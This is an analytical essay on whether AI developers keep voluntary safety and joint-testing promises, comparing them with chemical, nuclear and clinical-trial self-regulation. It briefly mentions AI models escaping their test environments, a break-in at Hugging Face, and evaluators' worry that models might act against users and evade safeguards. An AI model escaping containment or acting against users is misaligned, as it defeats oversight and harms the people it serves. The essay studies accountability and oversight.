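In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside experts had tested the model. But it told TIME magazine that the British government's AI Security Institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. The dispute caused Google some embarrassment and apparently no other harm. It may have done some good, because Google published the safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model in November.

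### Early access for the British institute

The British institute had already had trouble getting models early. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented this as a breakthrough. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the big developers were still releasing models without giving the institute early access, though Google DeepMind was a partial exception.

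Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Other companies worried about facing separate tests in every country. The summit statement also left unclear what the companies had promised, since it specified no models, dates or level of access. A company could stay on good terms with the institute and keep discussing the details while releasing its models.

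Access then improved, though no law had changed. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and late that year the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before the public could use them. Access may have improved partly because of public criticism and partly because the institutes had by then hired good people and worked out how to run the tests. These developers did roughly what they had agreed to, about a year late.

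### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024, both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI said that it was spreading the work across its other research teams.

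Within two weeks Leike had joined Anthropic, a direct rival. This is the clearest case of a company losing something by breaking a professional norm, since a well-known researcher quit and said why. But the penalty came after the team had gone without its computing power for months, and it did not bring the team back.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) points out that OpenAI faced no formal consequence for dissolving the team. Rost rates accountability under the developers' voluntary commitments as "failing", the lowest of four grades. A passing grade would require that outsiders can see what a company does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and rely on that body to impose consequences. The grade is one analyst's judgment, but it is hard to name a body that could have made OpenAI explain itself.

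### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic made the most demanding promise of any developer. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

The policy did constrain Anthropic in May 2025. The company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon, so it launched the model with the stricter safeguards that the policy required. These included filters that sometimes block harmless questions, which is a commercial drawback. About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights from certain employees with access to the systems that handle them. Anthropic published the change, so it had not broken its word, but being able to adjust the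 standard so soon before the launch made it easier to meet.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise to pause even if rivals did not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without firm thresholds danger could grow gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm.

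The change does not seem to have hurt the company's finances. By late September, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

### Revising a promise without pointing to the change

Anthropic loosened its policy by openly revising it, at least on the main point. A company breaks a promise when it fails to do what the promise requires while the promise still stands. When it openly revises a promise, people learn what to expect and can object or make other plans. Much of what developers have done falls between the two, because they published a new text without clearly saying what had changed.

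In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens. Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks, along with any explanations the companies had published for their revisions, and traced individual commitments from one version to the next. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

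Anthropic's version 3.0 made 86 material changes. In its explanation, Anthropic properly identified 28 of them, referred vaguely to another 31, for instance by naming a group of commitments, and left out the remaining 27. One of the omitted changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic often publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not for this revision, its largest.

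Across the eight revisions that came with an explanation, companies failed to identify 64% of material changes properly and did not mention 30% at all. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. xAI published no explanation for any of the four revisions that Zhu traced.

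One of these changes directly affects testing by outsiders. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version left third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, but OpenAI did not mention this in any of the 12 items in its list of changes. An outside tester who relied on the list would have thought the old promise still applied.

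Companies failed to properly identify 67% of the changes in framework revisions published after California's SB 53 took effect, compared with 60% in earlier revisions. There were only three revisions before the law and five after, too few to show much about its effect. A company can comply with the law by explaining why it changed its framework, without listing the changes.

Zhu's figures have some weaknesses. AI models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, the share of changes that companies had not properly identified fell from 58% to between 52% and 55%, so the pattern held. Zhu also draws no conclusion about motives. People who write lists of changes may emphasize the new parts simply because they are proudest of them. Nearly all the old texts are still available,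 so a determined reader can compare them, as Zhu did.

### What follows for joint tests

Apart from OpenAI's loss of staff, nobody seems to have documented a measurable penalty for any of these lapses, such as a fine, a cancelled contract or a drop in sales. Some penalties may have gone unnoticed, because the AI business has grown so fast that a modest loss of customers would not show up in the totals. Developers do face lawsuits, but over damage rather than broken promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a proposed class action that relies on a California law against computer fraud to sue OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face.

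This matters for the worked example of a repeated joint test, which assumed that a developer caught cheating loses every later round. Suppose it loses only a share s of their value. The condition for staying then becomes

d ≥ 6/(6 + 10qs),

where d is again the weight the developer puts on the next round and q is the chance of being caught. If everyone notices the breach (q = 1) but the developer loses just a tenth of what it would have gained from later rounds (s = 0.1), it stays only if d is at least 0.86. With the full penalty, 0.375 was enough. Better detection would not help much in a world where people notice a broken promise and carry on as before.

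But s is probably higher in a joint test than it was for these pledges. Nearly all of them were promises by a single company to the public, which had given nothing in return and had nothing to withhold. A testing partner has given access to its own model, knows what it is owed, and can withdraw that access the next day. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both finished the tests and published their results. That is only one case, and the terms were easy, but it is more relevant to joint testing than the record of late documents.

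Anthropic's reason for loosening its policy, that it did not want to hold back alone, also applies less to a joint test. A shared testing agreement puts the same burden on every member, so a developer that wants to leave needs a different excuse. It also needs its partner's consent to change the terms, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its own policy at will.

Some of the broken promises, such as the one to commit a fifth of a company's computing power, were also far more expensive to keep than a promise of two weeks' access to a model already on sale for a joint test. The public record therefore probably understates how likely companies are to follow through on tests like the one in 2025. It is a better guide to tests of unreleased models, where a delay could make a company lose its lead. The lapses over Gemini 2.5 Pro and the British institute both happened at that stage.

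Hardly any of the companies that fell short announced that they were abandoning a promise. Instead, they published late, decided that a release was only experimental, or left a line out of the new version. If joint testing fails, it will probably fail in the same way, with companies quietly not doing what they promised. Drafters of a testing agreement could start by defining "release" to include experimental releases.

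### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI.) Because they made the same promises on the same day, the accord is a little closer to a joint agreement than the earlier pledges were. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta and Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

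The text fills about a page. Each company commits to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
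2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The clause about hacking followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI escaped their test environments.

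The accord states no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive promises.

Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks was content that the companies were "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thought the accord was in many ways a positive step but left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. On the day of the signing,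 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had ignored staff who raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. That is a worrying sign for the accord, because its first two layers are internal.

A developer could comply with all four layers of the accord without opening its models to a rival or taking part in a joint test. The outside audit comes closest to joint testing, but each company chooses its own auditor and the findings go to that company's board, so other developers may never see them.

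The accord originally had no dates. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that a government task force on AI took charge of carrying out the accord and adopted its charter in October. On 3 December, the task force met the companies and agreed on some deadlines with them. SpaceX now appeared in place of xAI, which it had absorbed. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

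The wording on the board committee is looser. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

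These are still better promises than those of 2023, because outsiders may be able to tell within weeks whether a company has kept some of them. The experience with Seoul suggests that most of the six will meet the December date, since hiring an auditor only requires signing a contract and the White House will be watching. It suggests much less about whether the auditors will get enough time and access to find problems.

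The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, sets no dates. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). It improves on the White House accord in that its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents. They also promise outside testing "where appropriate", without common limits on risk, so a developer can skip any test it considers inappropriate and still claim to have kept its word.

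## Whether partners can see that a developer is backing out

A developer's reputation suffers only for lapses that others notice. Those who trust reputation to enforce joint testing expect partners to notice much of what a developer does, because there are few companies and their engineers know what a proper test looks like. Critics expect a reluctant developer to stay in the agreement but do less than it agreed to, as several developers did with their public promises. In the worked example, whether a moderately patient developer cheated depended on its chance of being caught.

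Older industries offer some evidence. American chemical companies graded themselves under a safety code, nuclear operators inspected each other in private, and a US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website. These industries differ in many ways besides how visible compliance is, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

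The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989 because it had lost the public's trust. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. According to the researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

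The industry's trade association required every member to adopt six codes with more than 100 practices. The codes specified what companies had to set up, but not how much they had to cut pollution. A company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association did not require an outside check, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A decade after introducing the codes, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

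In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

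Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace.

King and Lenox suggest that membership in Responsible Care worked as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could see which companies belonged but not how hard they were trying, so a poor performer could join to look respectable (adverse selection) and any member could reduce its efforts after joining (moral hazard). Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding. The whole industry shares the harm from one company's bad conduct, so each company has less reason to improve its own.

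Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would make them look dirtier. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that the few companies that joined or left during the period did not change much. Their models also explained little of the variation in emissions, since pollution tends to fall in jumps when a plant installs new equipment. Their finding of no sign that membership helped is better supported than their suggestion that it did harm.

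The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found stronger evidence of harm in the years 1988 to 2001. To try to correct for dirtier companies being more likely to join, they used outside factors such as regulatory pressure to predict membership. Plants owned by members emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. That is a large difference, given that plants in the sample were reducing pollution by about 4% a year. The estimate assumes that the outside factors affected pollution only through membership, which is hard to verify.

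Emissions figures were public throughout, but researchers needed toxicity weights and a statistical model to work out which members were lagging, and most customers and neighbours would never do that analysis. A developer that announces it takes part in joint testing could similarly hide poor follow-through, if the announcement is all that outsiders can easily check.

The industry responded to criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, an industry official told the Duke Chronicle (2002). It later required independent auditors to certify members' management systems. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. There is less evidence on whether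 certification reduced pollution. A certificate mainly confirms that a company has working procedures, so it's an imperfect guide to emissions. Similarly, an auditor might confirm that an AI developer has a procedure for joint tests without noticing that the tests were weak.

### Nuclear operators that inspected each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. They had a strong reason to watch each other. The commentator Jack Devanney points out that federal law in effect made the operators each other's insurers, so an accident at one plant could cost all of them money.

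INPO's system works roughly like this:

1. Members help to write standards for running a plant and commit themselves to meeting them.
2. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at each site, watching people work and interviewing them.
3. INPO sends the company a critical report and a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which it does not publish.
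4. At a private annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, INPO's head goes through the ratings. An executive whose plant scored badly has to sit among colleagues who would help to pay for an accident there.
5. The industry's own insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Devanney thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant that did not belong to INPO.
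6. If a company still does not improve, INPO can approach its board or tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can shut the plant.

The NRC has described this arrangement as unusual. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* notes that the industry oversees INPO but also gave it "ample authority" to press individual members for change. INPO then had only 27 members, and a broad AI testing scheme might include more developers than that.

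Plants became much more reliable. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time in the three years before 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Running time is an indirect measure of safety, since a plant with serious faults tends to stand idle. The article credited chief executives' involvement and private peer review, and played down federal authority and public embarrassment. *Hostages of Each Other*, the main book on INPO, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, also presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. But Rees gives the regulator more credit than the article does, calling it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", as King and Lenox note.

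INPO did not cause all of the improvement. Operators gained experience, and the NRC tightened its rules after the accident. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram later estimated that the deregulation and consolidation of electricity companies raised performance by about 10%. For much of INPO's early history, the companies had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing a visiting engineer how they worked. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would be less open.

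Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, is a useful test of whether being seen by peers is enough. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems "longstanding", according to a chronology by TMIA, a local watchdog group. In 1985 a federal inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the plant went on running. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO sent the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the chairman and president left within months. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

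INPO saw the trouble at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown, but management ignored its private criticism. The same criticism became much harder to ignore once the reactors were idle and losing money. King and Lenox report that INPO twice took its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

The regulator itself was not very tough. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, quotes an NRC commissioner accusing the commission's majority in 1985 of "open hostility to the regulatory mission". But the NRC could close a plant, and every chief executive knew it. No one now has comparable power over a developer that neglects a joint test.

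### Clinical trials and a law without fines

Outsiders can see much more easily whether the sponsors of drug trials follow through. Many sponsors have to register their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, and post a summary of the results within a year of the trial's main completion date. Anyone can look up a trial and see whether its results are missing. Congress passed the reporting law in 2007, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not enforce it with fines until a 2016 rule, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. The fines can exceed $10,000 a day.

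Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked the 4,209 trials whose results were due under the new rule by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and at any time for 64%. The typical trial missed the deadline by about two months. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did better than those with few. The FDA had not fined any sponsors.

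This was a legal duty with a precise deadline, and missing the deadline left a public trace. Most sponsors missed it anyway, and they had little reason to fear the law. People who favour an outside authority for AI therefore cannot assume that a law will be enough.

Some of the failures were probably due to neglect. A small university team may forget to report or run out of money, while a large sponsor can employ someone to handle the paperwork. Many researchers publish in a journal and ignore the database. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had posted summary results in a registry for 46% of them and published articles on 69%, but they had reported results in any form within five years for only 81%.

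Before the new rule took effect, Goldacre (2015), a doctor and campaigner for open research, argued in *How to Get All Trials Reported* for public audits to check which trials were missing results, and for holding individuals accountable for the missing results. His team at Oxford later built websites that list overdue trials by sponsor.

Naming sponsors had mixed results. In 2015 the news site STAT named American universities and companies with poor records, and two years later it found that many had improved considerably. Goldacre's American tracker went online in early 2018, but his team found no improvement in compliance after July of that year.

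British universities responded better when somebody followed up. In 2018 Goldacre and colleagues reported that companies had posted results for 68% of trials due on the European register, compared with 11% for universities and other non-commercial sponsors. A parliamentary committee then wrote to British universities asking them to improve, and many did, but they did not give the American database the same attention. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counts 1,468 of their trials without results there in October 2020, about nine in ten of those due. US law required results for only four of them. The universities reported where someone in authority was checking, which is not quite the same as accepting a general norm of openness.

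Light enforcement might be quite effective here. The FDA has found that most sponsors comply after a first warning letter, without any fine. The person who receives a letter learns that somebody has noticed the lapse, but may not learn this from a league table on a website.

Trial registries are better at revealing a missing report than a weak one. Goldacre's group compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with what the researchers had said beforehand they would measure. Only nine trials had reported everything properly. In the other 58, researchers had left out planned measurements or added new ones without saying so. Medical research has strong professional norms, but the journals were slow to enforce them, and published only 23 of the letters the group sent about these trials.

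### What a testing partner can notice

Joint testing of AI models has elements of all these schemes. A partner is an expert inspector like INPO's, but the public mostly sees only that a company is taking part, as with Responsible Care. The table lists some ways a developer might quietly do less than it agreed.

| What the developer does | Would its partner notice? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
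| Opens access late | Yes, at once | A dated access log |
| Leaves a safeguard switched on | Probably, from unexpected refusals | A signed list of active filters |
| Supplies a more cautious model than customers get | Only by comparing the two | Repeating some tests on the public version |
| Skips the hardest tests of its partner's model | Perhaps, from gaps in the prompts it receives | A list of tests registered in advance |
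| Finds a flaw in its partner's model and says nothing | Probably not | Raw results lodged with a third party |
| Agrees with its partner that both will go easy | The partner is involved | An outside evaluator |

Simple statistics can expose a substituted model. Suppose the model that customers use gives in to 20% of jailbreak prompts, while the one supplied for testing gives in to 10%. The partner sends n prompts to each. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone would typically move it) is

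√[(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9)/n] = √(0.25/n).

With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the gap of 10 points is two standard errors, which is suspicious but could be bad luck. With 1,200 prompts, about the size of OpenAI's jailbreak test in 2025, the standard error is about 1.4 points and the gap is nearly seven standard errors. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because OpenAI's prompts were variations on only 60 questions. For an unreleased model, the partner would have to wait until launch to compare, and the developer could truthfully reply that it had updated the model in the meantime.

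Advance registration would be the most useful practice to copy from clinical trials. Outsiders can notice a missing trial result only because the sponsor declared the trial at the start. Before each round, developers could publish a list of the models, test categories and reporting dates, leaving out any prompts that would spoil the tests. Outsiders could then see which reports were overdue, and perhaps which categories had been dropped. The planned industry standards body could keep the register. Someone would still need to chase late reports, or they might stay overdue, as many have on ClinicalTrials.gov.

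Partners also have to be free to tell others what they noticed. Suppose a partner has a 60% chance of noticing that a developer is holding back, and a 50% chance of being allowed to disclose it. Staff, customers and officials then have a 30% chance of hearing about it. If the agreement forbids disclosure, that chance falls to zero, however alert the partner is.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators can see things that a rival cannot, because a developer may let them into its offices. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for this access partly because some serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Those risks may depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo also argued that testing the final version could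 not have caught problems like those behind the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development.

When Amodei promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, he also promised evaluators freedom to publish. They could report key findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's editorial control (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). They could also say what access they had or had not received. OpenAI made a similar promise within days.

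A month later, both companies were trying to limit that freedom, according to a Reuters report of 13 October summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Two people familiar with the talks said that until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over publication. The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working inside one laboratory might carry its secrets to another. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

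Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

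These concerns are reasonable, especially in an industry where one good training method can be worth a lot of money. But the approval right that Anthropic described for new firms is hard to reconcile with a promise of no editorial control.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It took about five weeks to go from a public promise to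 having evaluators in place, much faster than developers moved with the British institute after Bletchley Park.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR published its original review alongside a version that accounted for corrections Anthropic was expected to make, so readers could see what had changed.

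The first test of the new arrangement came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether they mattered, and the report included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

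METR's access still gave the public information it would otherwise have missed. Anthropic's public report in August had described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

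Neither company broke its agreement here, and METR seems to have had real freedom over its conclusions. But readers have to trust METR's judgment because they cannot check most of the evidence behind it. Cotra (2026) had warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against relying on opaque judgments in a field with no settled methods for measuring loss of control. An auditor's opinion means more in an older field because others know what the auditor must have checked.

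### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported safety researchers' complaints that this fell far short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacted Apollo's team, the team had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

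Employees know which tests a manager cancelled and which model a team decided not to mention, so an evaluator who may speak only to approved employees is less likely to notice that a developer is quietly failing to do what it agreed to. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to others, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

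Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail. Transluce accepts no payment, and its staff get six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can see the models' raw reasoning and some internal tests. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

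Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more serious because it covers the stage at which Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. It has authority, but it is part of the OpenAI organisation.

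Apollo has a team of six for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not demand cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

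Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger promise. Companies similarly failed to point out what they had weakened in their revised safety frameworks. OpenAI may yet use the pilots to work up to fuller access, since Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

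On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. If OpenAI reduced the access after agreeing to more, this would be a fairly clear example of a developer quietly failing to do what it agreed to. If the limits were in the agreement from the start, OpenAI had only bargained hard. Either way, the public knows about the limits because Apollo insisted on being able to describe them.

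An evaluator that works with several companies can also compare them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR could say that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to notice if one starts offering less than the other. A ban on working at two laboratories at once would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent this comparison if it applied to whole organisations.

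## Whether promises hold when leaving pays

Even if partners could see everything a developer did in a joint test, people would disagree about whether it would keep the agreement once breaking it became profitable. Those who trust reputation and professional standing think that making a promise itself influences behaviour, because people who give their word usually feel bound by it. Sceptics side with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". They expect a developer to keep its promises only while doing so requires little sacrifice.

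### Agreements with and without penalties

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested Hobbes's claim in a series of experiments. Groups of eight people played for 20 to 30 rounds, dividing tokens between two markets each time. One paid a safe 5 cents per token. The other worked like a fishery, which pays well if people fish a little and badly if they fish too much. If the group put X tokens into this shared market, it returned 23X − 0.25X² cents, split among the players in proportion to the tokens each had put in.

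With ten tokens each, players who think only of themselves should end up putting in eight apiece and earning 66 cents a round. If they held the group's total to 36, each would earn 91 cents. But a player who put in all ten while the others stuck to that plan would make about $1.26. Standard game theory predicts that letting the players talk will change nothing, since anyone can agree to the plan and then ignore it.

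Ostrom (1999) reported in *Tragedies of the Commons* that talking made a large difference. Players talked face to face before each round, then made their choices in private and learned only the group's total. With ten tokens each, players achieved 37% of the possible gain in silence and nearly 100% once they could talk. They broke their agreement on only 19 of 368 occasions, or 5%. Nobody knew who had broken it, so the others scolded the culprits in general terms, such as "Some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon," and this was often enough to make them stop.

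When players had 25 tokens each, the temptation was greater and their word held less well.

| Rules with 25 tokens each | Share of the possible gain | How often players broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No talking | −3% | no agreement |
| Fines only | 39%, but the cost of fining wiped out the improvement | no agreement |
| Talking before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Talking once, then fines | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining | – |
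| Players adopt their own agreement and fines | 93% | 4% |
| Players fail to adopt one | 56% | 42% |

A player paid between 5 and 20 cents to fine someone, and the target lost between 10 and 80 cents. Most fines hit people who had put in too much, but some fined players took revenge on whoever they suspected of fining them. The last two rows come from six groups of experienced players, four of which adopted an agreement. Because the groups chose whether to adopt one, the two that did not may have been less cooperative from the start.

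So Hobbes was wrong about small temptations, though the players' promises became less reliable as the temptation grew. Groups did best when they had both an agreement and a penalty, which the members imposed themselves. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, which pools 187 results from similar games, also found that rewards and punishments worked about as well without a central authority in charge of them as with one.

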